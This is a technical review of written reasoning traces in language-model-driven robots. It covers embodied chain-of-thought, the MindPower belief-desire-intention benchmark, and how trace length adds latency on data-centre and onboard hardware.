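# Readable reasoning and output length in embodied agents

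## Embodied agents and the reasoning they write before acting

An embodied agent is a system that perceives a physical or simulated environment and acts in it. Examples include robot arms, humanoid robots, self-driving cars and simulated household helpers. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) also includes talking avatars and AI glasses, but excludes remote-controlled machines and those that only run a fixed programme.

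Many recent embodied agents run on language models, and some of them write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a reasoning trace, may describe the objects in view, the plan, the next motion, or what a nearby person seems to want. People can read the trace when a robot does something odd. The trace also takes time to produce, during which the robot either waits or continues with an older decision.

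Most of what follows uses one small task as an example. A robot arm stands at a table with a camera pointed at the scene, and someone tells it to put a mushroom in a white cup.

### How a language model moves an arm

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers. It processes the text so far, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again to get the next. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore takes twenty runs, and no run can start before the previous one has finished. The model processes existing text much faster because it can handle all the tokens together, so the time it takes to respond depends mainly on the length of its output.

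A vision-language model does the same with images added to its input, so it can take a picture and a question and write an answer. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, turned models of this type into robot controllers by treating movements as text. They divided each dimension of the arm's motion into 256 equal bins and wrote each action as eight whole numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the opening of the gripper, and one for whether the task is over. The model learned to output these numbers the same way it outputs words. Brohan and colleagues called this new class of system the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Their largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and produced one to three actions a second. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five.

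A robot arm that gets a new command three times a second moves slowly and jerkily. Later systems therefore predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions from one call of the model. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a chunk holds 20 actions and lasts exactly one second, because the simulated robot takes 20 commands a second. Chunking reduces the number of calls, but if the actions are still tokens, longer chunks require longer outputs. *LLaDA-VLA* (2025) uses seven tokens for each time step, so one second of motion at 20 commands a second would take 140 tokens. The way a designer encodes actions therefore determines much of the output length, a point that *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) makes about all policies that generate action tokens.

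More recent VLAs mostly avoid the problem by handing the movement to an action expert, as *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) recounts. An action expert is a separate part of the network that turns the main model's internal representation into continuous motion. The one in *$\pi_0$* (2024) has 300 million parameters in a model of 3.3 billion, and it produces 50 future actions at once. The usual technique is flow matching. Training takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, some random noise $\epsilon$ and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and blends them:

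$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

The expert takes the blend as input and learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and follows its predicted direction in a few steps to a usable chunk. The model in *ScaleVLA* (2026) takes four steps, all of which reuse what the large model computed from the camera image and the instruction, so the large model runs once per chunk.

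A hundred tokens of text still require about a hundred sequential passes through the large model. In a VLA with an action expert, writing the reasoning can therefore easily take longer than producing the movement.

### Planners and controllers

"Robot control" covers two jobs done at very different speeds. A high-level planner chooses steps. The system in *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), built for simulated homes, outputs steps such as open(fridge) and pick_up(milk). Each step takes seconds to carry out and does not specify how far to turn a joint. A motor controller supplies that information. The action expert in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) issues joint angles and gripper commands 50 times a second. An even faster loop often runs below the motor controller. Fung and colleagues propose that large learned models send commands fewer than 20 times a second and leave the joint torques,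 which change every few milliseconds, to conventional controllers.

In the mushroom task, a planner might output four steps in total, while a controller sending 50 commands a second would output 500 if the arm needs ten seconds. Writing for two seconds before each planner step would slow the robot only a little, by eight seconds in total, but doing so before each motor command would make it useless, because the delays would add up to about 17 minutes.

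Several systems do both jobs and write text at both levels. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a planning model that receives a request to pack a suitcase for London, looks up the weather forecast and sends a VLA the instruction to pack the rain jacket. The VLA splits this instruction into segments of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket out of the wardrobe. It can then write an inner monologue of primitive motions, such as moving the gripper left. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, the model also writes its current sub-task, but less often than it produces actions.

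### Where the written reasoning came from

The first language models in robotics were planners, and the text they wrote was their output. In Brohan and colleagues' description, the language model broke a command into primitives such as picking and placing, and separate low-level controllers carried them out. Those controllers did not benefit from what the language model had learned from the web.

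Meanwhile, researchers working on text alone had found that language models solve complex problems better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Brohan and colleagues tried this on a VLA by training a variant of RT-2 for a few hundred more steps on data with a one-line plan between the instruction and the action. When told "I'm hungry", the model would write that it planned to pick up a chocolate bar, and then write the eight numbers that began the movement. They report that this variant could follow more sophisticated commands, but they support this only with example runs and give no success rates.

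The model writes its reasoning trace first, and its action depends on that trace. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) treats such reasoning as a separate type of output, defined as text that describes the decision process leading to some further output. It distinguishes this from language that only names the motion.

### Embodied chain-of-thought

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave the idea its first detailed test on a VLA. They trained OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, to write a fixed series of steps before every action. They argued that a robot needs more than a verbal plan, because a model can write "pick up the mushroom, go to the cup" without taking into account where the cup is. The later steps of the trace therefore require the model to specify locations in the image.

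The table lists the steps in order, with a lightly paraphrased trace from the trained model on the mushroom task and the source of each step's training examples.

| Step | What the model writes | In the mushroom task | Source of the training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction, rephrased | Put the mushroom in the white cup | Gemini 1.0, a large language model |
| Plan | The steps to the goal | Reach the mushroom, pick it up, go to the cup, put it in | Gemini 1.0 |
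| Subtask | The step due now, and why | Go to the cup, since the gripper already holds the mushroom | Gemini 1.0 |
| Move | A direction, and why | Down, since the cup is below the arm | Recorded arm positions; Gemini 1.0 for the reason |
| Gripper | The hand's position in the image | 111, 61 | Image detectors combined with recorded arm positions |
| Objects | Names and bounding boxes | White cup at 124, 25, 176, 113; a wooden table | Grounding DINO, an object detector |

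The model listed the wooden table twice, with nearly the same coordinates, and each of those numbers was a token. The reasoning trace raised the output from 7 tokens per time step to about 350.

No large robot dataset included reasoning, and writing millions of traces by hand was impractical, so Zawalski and colleagues added them to existing data automatically. They ran a chain of existing models over the more than 2.5 million time steps in Bridge V2, a collection of 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm remotely. A vision-language model described each scene, and an object detector used that description to find the objects and draw boxes around them. For the motion label, a simple rule compared the arm's position with its position four steps later and listed every direction in which it had moved by more than a threshold. The rule allows 729 different labels, but only 54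 appeared in more than 0.1% of cases, and "stop" was by far the most common. Gemini then received the instruction, the scene description and the list of motions, and wrote the plan, the subtasks and the reasons. The whole process took seven days.

Gemini received a prompt stating that the robot had completed its task and requesting reasoning to justify each recorded move. So the traces in the training data are rationales that a second model wrote after the fact. They may well be sensible, but they don't record what the human operators were thinking when they moved the arm.

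The headline result is a rise of 28 percentage points in success rate over OpenVLA, with no additional robot data. It rests on 314 trials per system on a real arm, which mixed familiar tasks with unfamiliar objects, spatial relations and instructions. The 28 points are the average over two camera positions:

| Camera view | OpenVLA | Subtask reasoning only | Full embodied trace |
|---|---|---|---|
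| Familiar | 44% | 48% | 66% |
| Unfamiliar | 30% | 48% | 64% |

The gap is much larger than the standard errors, which are about four points. OpenVLA and the new policy used the same base model and demonstrations. The middle column supports the argument for looking at the image, since a model that reasoned only about subtasks did clearly worse than one that also wrote down positions and boxes. The full version even beat RT-2-X, a closed model about seven times its size and trained on more robot data, which scored 47 and 48 percent.

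Individual tasks differed widely from the average. On "put the edible object in the bowl", where the robot must work out which object is meant, success under the familiar camera rose from 25 to 88 percent. On putting a mushroom in a tall cup, it fell from 80 to 30 percent. The trials also used only one type of arm, and the traces contained knowledge from Gemini and the detectors that plain OpenVLA never received. The comparison with OpenVLA doesn't show how much of the gain came from writing the text at run time and how much came from training on it.

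The approach has since spread to larger systems. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a sizable improvement on multi-step tasks when its VLA writes out its thinking. The traces consist mainly of the next step and a description of the motion, so they are simpler than the 2024 format. The report also claims that the traces make the robot easier to interpret, and offers qualitative evidence for this.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

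A robot that helps in a home also needs to reason about people, who don't feature in the mushroom trace. The usual vocabulary for this comes from the belief–desire–intention (BDI) scheme, which explains an action by what an agent believes, wants, and has committed to doing. Theory of mind is the ability to infer these states in others and use them to predict others' actions or decide how to respond.

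Zhang and colleagues give a standard example with a misplaced object. Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves. David comes in and puts it in the refrigerator. Alice returns and walks around, apparently searching. A robot that saw all this believes the apple is in the refrigerator. To make sense of Alice's behaviour, it must also believe that she thinks the apple is on the table. If it knew only where the apple was, it would have no reason to open the refrigerator. From the mismatch between its belief and Alice's, the robot can form a desire to help her and an intention to fetch the apple, then plan to walk to the refrigerator, open it, take the apple and go to Alice.

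Zhang and colleagues call the robot's estimate of what Alice believes a second-order belief. Developmental psychologists usually call this first-order theory of mind and keep "second-order" for one level further up, such as what David thinks Alice believes. Here the term has the robotics sense. Fung and colleagues want agents to hold such estimates in a "mental world model", which would also cover a person's goals, intentions and emotions. This model need not be text, but the system in *MindPower* writes out each of these states before it acts.

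### Tokens, time and what a reader learns

Written reasoning can improve a decision and lets a person inspect it. But the model must generate the reasoning token by token, and when the trace comes first, the agent can't act until the trace is complete. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their system, whose explicit chain keeps the reasoning interpretable but "inevitably increases the number of output tokens".

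The trade-off involves three quantities that don't always change together: the number of tokens written, the latency, and the rate at which the robot executes commands. Latency is the time from an observation until the action based on it is ready. It depends on the token count, but also on the hardware, how often the model writes, and whether the text comes before or after the action. *ScaleVLA* measures latency and execution rate separately. An arm can work smoothly through a one-second chunk at 20 commands a second while the decision behind the chunk is already out of date. If the next chunk takes longer than a second to arrive, the arm runs out of commands.

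How much a person can learn from the output is the hardest of the three to measure, and length is a poor guide to it. A reader learns nothing from two more bounding boxes around the same wooden table. The text may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match the computation that determined the action. Zawalski and colleagues warn that their model could write one plan and then deviate from it when choosing the movement. The robot would then have generated the whole trace, and the person reading it would be misled about what the arm was about to do.

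## A six-layer chain from perception to action

Zhang and colleagues built MindPower to test whether a household robot can work out what a person believes and wants, and act on it. It consists of simulated home scenes and a model trained on them. For each scene, the model writes six layers in a fixed order: perception, belief, desire, intention, decision and action. The first five are prose, and the sixth is a list of high-level commands.

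### Scenes and labels

The benchmark has 590 scenes, each with a short video and a reference text for all six layers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, drafted the stories, and five annotators removed the implausible ones. The team then re-enacted each story in one of two home simulators, VirtualHome or ThreeDWorld, which took 25 to 70 minutes per scene. People wrote MindPower's reference texts and GPT-4o checked them, whereas models produced the reasoning in the robot-arm data of Zawalski and colleagues.

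In 390 of the scenes, someone holds a false belief, usually about where an object is, and the robot has to notice and correct it. When the camera can't see where the object ended up, the reference action is just to tell the returning person that it has moved.

In the other 200 scenes, nobody states the goal. For example, a person puts a carrot on a cutting board and starts looking around, and the robot should infer that a knife is missing. In another, someone is reading when the power fails, then gets up and wanders about, presumably looking for candles. In 87 of these scenes the clues are in a conversation, and 17 involve people with special needs, such as a wheelchair user or a small child who can't reach high places.

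Earlier benchmarks of this kind mostly ended with a multiple-choice question about what a character believes. MindPower adds a moment when the belief causes trouble, such as Alice coming back and searching, and the robot must decide what to do about it.

### The apple example, layer by layer

The table paraphrases each layer of the chain that Zhang and colleagues published for the scene with Alice's apple and gives the length of the layer's original text.

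| Layer | What it should contain | In the apple scene | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is happening | Alice leaves the apple on the table, David puts it in the refrigerator, and Alice returns and walks around | 38 words |
| Belief | What the robot believes, and what it thinks the person believes | Alice is looking for the apple and thinks it is on the table, but it is in the refrigerator | 29 words |
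| Desire | The state the robot would like to bring about | Alice has her apple, and her belief fits the facts again | 28 words |
| Intention | What the robot commits itself to doing | Fetch the apple from the fridge and hand it over | 14 words |
| Decision | The choice that fulfils the intention | Correct Alice's belief by opening the refrigerator and giving her the apple | 17 words |
| Action | Commands to carry out | walk(fridge), open(fridge), pick(apple), walk(Alice) | 4 commands |

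The robot writes 126 words before its four commands, or about 32 words per command. The ratio is similar in a second published example, where a fire hydrant blocks a man in a wheelchair and the robot writes 71 words before two commands that move the hydrant out of his way.

The layers differ considerably in how informative they are. The belief layer is the most informative, because a reader couldn't reconstruct it from the commands. A person who sees the robot fetch an apple doesn't know that it thinks Alice is searching for one. If she is actually looking for her phone, a person reading the belief layer can spot the mistake before the robot moves. The intention and decision layers describe almost the same act. The desire layer is also partly predictable, because the prompt that Zhang and colleagues gave to untrained models requires it to express a wish to help the person in every scene.

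The chain also reveals a missing step. The intention and the decision both end with Alice receiving the apple, but the last command is walk(Alice), which leaves the robot standing next to her, holding the apple. The commands alone look like a complete plan, and a reader notices the gap only by comparing them with the intention. The commands also leave the fridge open. In a similar example with a mug, which Zhang and colleagues put in their prompt, the commands close the dishwasher and end with give(mug, David).

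The cause may be that the published list of supported actions doesn't include "give". But annotators used the command in at least one other scene, where the reference answer ends in give(cup, owner). A simulator run would have revealed the problem, but MindPower doesn't include one. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MindHelper*, a follow-up from the same group, that the environment never executes MindPower's predicted actions.

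### A reward for complete chains

Zhang and colleagues trained their model in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to reproduce the annotators' chains. The model received 32 frames from each video and went through the training scenes five times.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own chains and learns from a score. Zhang and colleagues used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes eight chains for the same scene, each chain $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and the method computes how far that reward lies above or below the average of the group:

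$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes chains with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point.

The reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{Mind}} + R_{\text{Format}}$$

$R_{\text{Mind}}$ measures how closely the content matches the annotators' chain. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, first converts both chains into short symbolic statements, each with a tag for whose action or belief it is. The reward then compares the two lists with ROUGE, a family of measures that count overlaps between sequences:

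$$R_{\text{Mind}} = 0.2\,R_{\text{atomic}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{local}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{global}}$$

$R_{\text{atomic}}$ counts the individual statements that match, and $R_{\text{local}}$ counts matching pairs of adjacent statements. $R_{\text{global}}$ uses the longest series of statements that occurs in the same order in both lists, with gaps allowed. This term has the largest weight, so the order of the reasoning matters a lot.

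The four apple commands can serve as a small example, although the real reward covers the whole chain. Suppose the model leaves out open(fridge). Three of the four reference commands match, so $R_{\text{atomic}}$ is 0.75. Only one of the reference's three neighbouring pairs, pick(apple) followed by walk(Alice), appears in the output, so $R_{\text{local}}$ is 0.33. The longest common subsequence contains three of the four commands, so $R_{\text{global}}$ is 0.75. The weighted sum is 0.625. This calculation divides matches by the number of items in the reference. Some versions of ROUGE also penalize extra items, and Zhang and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

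$R_{\text{Format}}$ is 1 if all six layers appear in the right order and 0 otherwise. Since $R_{\text{Mind}}$ can't exceed 1 either, a chain that skips the desire layer loses as much as one that gets every statement wrong. Once all eight chains in a group have the right format, they all receive the same point, which cancels out when the method subtracts the average, leaving only differences in content.

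Neither part penalises length. A version of ROUGE that deducts for surplus items would discourage additional claims but not wordiness, because Qwen3-Max discards the wording before the comparison. A belief layer of 60 words earns the same reward as one of 20 if both reduce to the same statements. The model can't shorten its output by dropping a layer, and the reward doesn't favour shorter layers.

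### Does the chain improve the action?

Zhang and colleagues separately tested the format on GPT-4o without training it. They prompted it to write the full chain, only the decision and action, or free-form step-by-step thinking followed by the decision and action.

The main measure for the last layer is action correctness, the share of the reference commands that also appear in the model's list. The measure for decisions is how similar in meaning the model's sentence is to the annotators', on a scale up to 100.

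| What GPT-4o writes before the action | Decision score, compared with the full chain | Action correctness |
|---|---|---|
| The five layers of prose | – | 2.91% |
| The decision only | 1.24 points lower | 0.82% |
| Free-form thinking and the decision | 4.89 points lower | 0.90% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their hierarchy substantially improves both decisions and actions. The results do suggest that more text isn't enough by itself, since free-form thinking barely changed action correctness compared with answering directly, and it made decisions worse. If the chain helps, it is probably because it makes the model address particular questions, such as what Alice believes. Zawalski and colleagues found something comparable on a real robot arm, where reasoning about subtasks alone helped less than a trace that also located objects.

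The comparison with free-form thinking is flawed, though, because the printed prompt for that condition contains no worked examples. The prompts for the full chain and the direct answer each contain two, with complete command lists. GPT-4o therefore had less guidance in the free-form condition on what a good decision looks like and how to write the commands, which may account for part of the gap.

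The numbers are also very small. Zhang and colleagues kept a fifth of the scenes for testing, or about 118. If action correctness is an average over scenes, 2.91% corresponds to between three and four completely correct command lists, and 0.82% corresponds to one. A few scenes could produce or erase such a difference. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, and standard ones would not settle whether the difference is real. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual formulas suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but estimate uncertainty inadequately on small, specialised ones.

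### The trained model

The trained model's results are much further from zero. The consistency score in the last column is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the layers follow from one another, keep to the robot's perspective and lead to useful help.

| System | Decision score | Action correctness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 56.66 | 26.26% | 8.19 |
| Trained model, both stages | 47.12 | 15.40% | 8.87 |
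| Fine-tuning only | 43.84 | 10.48% | 8.78 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.68 | 0.40% | 6.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 23.79 | 0.15% | 6.72 |
| GPT-4o | 34.35 | 2.91% | 8.05 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 33.87 | 2.54% | 8.56 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 34.57 | 1.35% | 8.72 |

The paper's main result for actions is the gap of 12.49 percentage points between the trained model and GPT-4o. This amounts to nearly fifteen complete command lists over the test scenes, so chance is a much less likely explanation than in the prompting experiment. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added about five points. Without fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing, presumably because the untrained model rarely wrote a chain good enough to learn from.

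This experiment doesn't show that the chain caused the improvement. The trained model was trained on about 472 scenes with their reference commands, while GPT-4o was given two examples. Isolating the effect of the written reasoning would require a second Qwen model trained on the same scenes to write only the decision and the commands, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report one.

The way Zhang and colleagues made the scenes may also have helped the trained model. GPT-4o wrote the false-belief stories from three templates, filling in objects and locations from a list. Someone places an object, someone else moves it, and a person comes back to look for it. The scenes were split at random, so the test set contains the same plots with different objects. A model could do fairly well by learning to fetch the moved object from its last location.

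Even nine trained human participants, who watched the videos and wrote their own reasoning and commands, matched only about a quarter of the reference commands. This score surely understates their ability to help Alice, because the measure compares each answer with a single reference list and penalises a sensible alternative or a different name for the same object.

Zhang and colleagues report a case in which this probably happened. A man in a wheelchair can't reach a cup on the kitchen counter. The reference commands are walk(kitchen_counter), pick(cup), walk(owner) and give(cup, owner). The trained model described a wine glass and wrote the same commands for a glass, plus reach(glass). If the measure requires exact matches, that answer scores 50%, although the man might well have got his drink.

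The follow-up, *MindHelper*, offers another hint that the measure is too strict. Its simulator does carry out the commands, and people judge from the videos whether the robot succeeded. MindClaw, the system Zhang and colleagues built for it, completed 14.36% of the tasks while matching only 5.88% of the reference commands. So the 15.40% in MindPower may understate how often the trained model would have helped. It still can't be treated as a success rate, because a list with most of the right commands can fail if one is missing.

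### Errors in the upper layers

When the action is wrong, the chain can show where the reasoning went wrong. GPT-4o also received the scene with the man and the cup. Its perception layer describes him reaching towards the refrigerator. The belief that he wants something from the refrigerator, the desire, the intention and the decision all follow from that description. The commands are to open the refrigerator and then assist(man), the second of which no controller could execute. Anyone who can see the kitchen can find the error in the first layer without searching the rest.

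Zhang and colleagues often observed this sort of failure. Untrained models tended to describe clothing and furniture instead of recording who moved what and in which order, and then inferred a goal from the room. For example, they inferred that a person in a kitchen wanted to clean the dishes, even when the video showed the person searching for something that someone else had taken. In scenes with dialogue, the open models did much better and sometimes beat the human participants. Apparently, they could reason about beliefs and goals stated in words but had trouble extracting them from behaviour.

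Correct actions are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues remark that their model can misidentify an object or misread the opening of a scene and still help correctly, as long as it gets the object's final location right. In the apple scene, the model could write in the perception layer that Alice had left the apple on a chair, and the robot would still go to the refrigerator. An error in an upper layer therefore doesn't reliably predict a wrong action, and some of what the model writes may have no influence on what it does. Zhang and colleagues say this happens because the model follows the chain to the object's final position, but they didn't test that explanation, for example by altering one layer and watching the action. Other researchers have run such tests of faithfulness on other systems.

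A chain can also be coherent without leading to the right commands. Gemini-2.5 Flash got a higher consistency score than the human participants, 8.72 against 8.19, but matched only 1.35% of the reference commands. GPT-4o's consistency ratings are rough, and naming differences may explain part of the mismatch. Still, the ratings are meant to reflect what a careful reader would think of the chain, and here a high rating is weak evidence that the robot can choose the right commands.

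### The cost of the text

Zhang and colleagues concede that the chain lengthens the output, but the paper, its supplement and the project page give no token counts for the chain, the direct answer or free-form thinking. They also give no response times.

The 126 words in the apple example come to roughly 170 tokens, since English text usually takes about four tokens for every three words. The layer labels and commands add a few dozen more. The direct answer still includes a decision, which takes 17 words in this scene, so the full chain adds only the four layers above it, which total 109 words or about 145 tokens. That extra length is probably acceptable for a planner that writes one chain per errand, but it would add up if the robot had to reconsider Alice's beliefs every time she moved.

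MindPower avoids that problem because the model watches a complete video and answers once. *MindHelper* has the problem because the robot observes the scene as it unfolds, and must help when someone is stuck and otherwise keep quiet. Among the models that Zhang and colleagues connected directly to the simulator, GPT-5.4 had the highest task completion rate, at just 3.80%, and it intervened at the right time in only about a tenth of the scenes that called for help.

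In the follow-up, GPT-5.4 used 9,036 tokens per episode and MindClaw used 4,511, although the figures don't separate input from output tokens. Dividing these totals by the average tokens per call gives about 37 calls per episode for GPT-5.4 and 29 for MindClaw, whose calls use about a third fewer tokens. MindClaw saves tokens by running its reasoning and action modules only when a dispatcher classifies the situation as requiring them. These figures don't show how many tokens MindPower's chain uses, because MindClaw is a different system with a different task.

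MindClaw also stores beliefs differently, in a table with one entry for where each object is and another for where each person thinks it is. For Alice's apple, the first entry would be the refrigerator and the second the table. A person can read these entries as easily as the 29 words of the belief layer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the entries, the share of completed tasks fell from 14.36% to zero. The dispatcher relies on them to decide when to act, so the result shows that this design needs them, but not whether a model could track the same beliefs internally.

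In the MindPower supplement, Zhang and colleagues propose developing "implicit mental-state modeling" based on the six layers, to shorten the reasoning while keeping it interpretable. The proposal is a single sentence, with no architecture or experiment to support it. People can currently inspect MindPower's beliefs, such as the belief that Alice is looking for her apple, because the model writes them down. The proposal doesn't explain how people would inspect those beliefs if the model stopped writing them down.

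## How longer reasoning delays the action

Even without published response times for MindPower, readers can roughly estimate the delay by multiplying the number of tokens the model writes by the time each token takes.

### From tokens to seconds

Suppose a model writes $T_r$ reasoning tokens and then $T_d$ decision tokens, which encode the action. It generates one token per pass, and each pass takes a time $\tau$. The action is ready after

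$$t = (T_r + T_d)\,\tau$$

Without the trace, it would be ready after $T_d\,\tau$. Dividing the first time by the second cancels $\tau$ and gives the slowdown:

$$\frac{T_r + T_d}{T_d} = 1 + \frac{T_r}{T_d}$$

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this ratio to a version of OpenVLA that they trained on simulated manipulation tasks. The model writes 172 reasoning tokens on average and 7 action tokens, so the ratio is 179/7, or about 26. The longest traces have 258 reasoning tokens, which gives a ratio of about 38. The original format of Zawalski and colleagues uses about 350 tokens per time step, which gives a ratio of about 50.

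These figures come from token counts, not measured times, and they depend heavily on how short the decision is. For a driving model, Lin and colleagues count 130 reasoning tokens and 3 for the navigation command, so the full output is 44 times as long as the command. But their sample answer also includes the coordinates of the turn, which a typical tokenizer would split into a dozen or more tokens. With 15 decision tokens, the ratio would be just under 10. The trace would still add the same delay, $T_r\,\tau$, which matters more than the ratio to a person waiting for the car to turn.

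### The time per token

To generate each token, the processor has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes per token. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (Waseem and Hassan, 2026) timed Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, on an H100, a graphics processor for data centres. One token took 9.6 milliseconds (ms), and reading the weights would account for about 3.7 ms of that. Merging many small operations into fewer large ones reduced the total to 5.7 ms.

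The model processes each prompt token much faster than it generates an output token, because it reads its weights once for the whole prompt. OpenVLA's prompt has 291 tokens, but the entire call, including the seven action tokens, takes 104 ms on an H100 without special optimisation. Generating 172 tokens at 9.6 ms each would take 1.65 seconds. According to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), computing speed limits prompt processing on most processors, while memory speed limits token generation.

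Extra tokens add this much delay even when they contain no reasoning. Waseem and Hassan also timed LLaVA-VLA, a model of the same size that writes 37 action tokens per call, and it took 484 ms. The 30 additional tokens therefore added about 380 ms, or 12.7 ms each. At that rate, a trace of 172 tokens would add 2.2 seconds to OpenVLA's call and make it 22 times as long. This is a rough estimate, since LLaVA-VLA also processes a larger image input.

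Computers small enough to fit on a robot have much slower memory than those in data centres. According to *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, the Jetson Thor, a module made for robots, reads 270 gigabytes a second, while a B100 reads 8,000. A model of OpenVLA's size has 14 gigabytes of weights, which the computer must read for each token. The Thor needs at least 52 ms to do this, so it can generate at most about 19 tokens a second.

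In *Characterizing VLA Models*, Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026) ran MolmoAct-7B, a VLA that reasons about space before it acts, on the Thor and its predecessor, the Orin. Each step took 20 to 30 seconds, which is 200 to 300 times too long for a robot running at 10 steps a second. Generating tokens, including the reasoning, took about three quarters of that time. The Thor has five times the Orin's computing power but was only 1.4 times as fast. Most of that gain came from its memory, which is 1.3 times as fast.

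### What a call costs without any text

The token ratio leaves out the work that a VLA does whether or not it writes a trace. It has to encode the camera image and process the prompt, and if it has an action expert, it also has to turn noise into an action chunk. Let $F$ be the time for this fixed work. The slowdown is then

$$\frac{F + (T_r + T_d)\,\tau}{F + T_d\,\tau}$$

Even a small $F$ lowers the slowdown ratio considerably. If the fixed work takes as long as writing 12 tokens, OpenVLA's ratio falls from 26 to 10. In a VLA whose action expert produces the movement, $T_d$ is zero, so the ratio is $1 + T_r\,\tau/F$.

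*Let It Be Simple* (2026) shows what $F$ consists of in five VLAs that write no trace. Reducing the action decoder from several denoising steps to one made calls 1.5 to 3.4 times as fast, so the extra steps had taken between 33% and 70% of the original time. In $\pi_0$, processing the images and instruction took 83% of the remaining time.

The steps of a model call also have different bottlenecks. On the small computers tested in *VLA-HWBench* (2026), the software routines for large calculations limited image encoding and the processing of long prompts, while the CPU limited image preparation. Faster memory would speed up the writing of the output more than any of these steps. The same reasoning trace can therefore delay the action by different amounts on different machines.

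### Measured slowdowns

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) reports that embodied chain-of-thought policies choose 0.3 to 0.5 actions per second on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The same architecture chooses 3 to 4 actions per second when it doesn't reason at run time. Reasoning therefore increases the time per action roughly tenfold, from about 0.3 seconds to two to three seconds.

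Chen and colleagues also advertise a threefold speed-up from leaving out the trace. This smaller figure compares the model without reasoning on the 4090 with an optimised reasoning model that reached 1 to 1.2 actions a second on an H100. They note that the optimisation does little to speed up models that don't reason.

Lu, You and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *TacitVLA*. They trained the same architecture with and without written reasoning and timed both versions on one H100 with the same software. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a call to the model took 147 ms without written reasoning and 495 ms with it. In simulated driving, a call took 127 ms without it and 269 ms with it.

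These slowdowns are much smaller than the token ratios, partly because the traces are short. One of the LIBERO traces used for training has 46 words, and the driving model usually writes a single sentence. The part of each model that writes text also has only about 2 billion parameters, so each token takes less time, while the fixed work takes well over 100 ms.

| Measurement | Without text | With text | Slowdown |
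|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, long manipulation tasks | 162–170 ms | 236–294 ms | 1.4–1.8 |
| Lu and colleagues, counting tasks | 127 ms | 220 ms | 1.7 |
| Lu and colleagues, driving | 127 ms | 269 ms | 2.1 |
| Lu and colleagues, LIBERO | 147 ms | 495 ms | 3.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, RTX 4090 | 250–330 ms | 2,000–3,300 ms | about 10 |

### When a call is too late

Whether half a second is too long depends on how many actions the robot still has in its queue. Waseem and Hassan calculate that if a robot takes 20 actions a second and gets one action per call, the model has 50 ms to respond. If the robot instead requests a new chunk of actions while $A_r$ actions remain, each lasting $\Delta$, the model has $A_r\,\Delta$. For SmolVLA, a small model that produces 50 actions at once, the request comes with 24 actions left, which gives it 1.2 seconds. A longer queue gives the model more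 time to write, but the robot then acts for longer on an old view of the scene.

On LIBERO, Lu and colleagues execute five actions per call, and those actions take 250 ms. Only the version without text can finish a call in that time. Writing the trace alone takes 345 ms, so speeding up the rest of the call wouldn't be enough for the version with text to meet the deadline. If each new call started as the arm began a set of five actions, the arm in that version would move for 250 ms and then stand still for 245 ms.

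In driving, the simulator expects a new decision every 100 ms, and the model misses that deadline even without a trace. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.8 metres during a call without a trace and 3.7 metres during a call with one. Lu and colleagues also tested long manipulation tasks in which a plan takes 7 to 11 seconds to carry out. Generating the text took 66 to 126 ms on average, depending on the task, and at most 225 ms for a single entry, so making the robot wait for it would hardly matter.

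Success rates from these simulators can hide the harm done by a late action. The driving simulator needs a decision at every 100 ms step, but each call takes longer than that, so the simulated traffic evidently pauses until the call finishes, whereas on a real road the other cars would keep moving. A policy tested this way gets any benefit of its reasoning without any harm from the delay.

Cutting off a reasoning trace at the deadline may be worse than writing none. *Think Less, Act Early* (2026) compares two policies. The one without reasoning took 92 ms and succeeded 91.2% of the time. The other had to fit its written reasoning into a 143 ms call and succeeded 78.8% of the time. The extra 51 ms leave room for only a few tokens on most hardware, so the second policy's action probably depended on unfinished reasoning. A model trained to write very short traces might do better.

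### One trace per errand or one per movement

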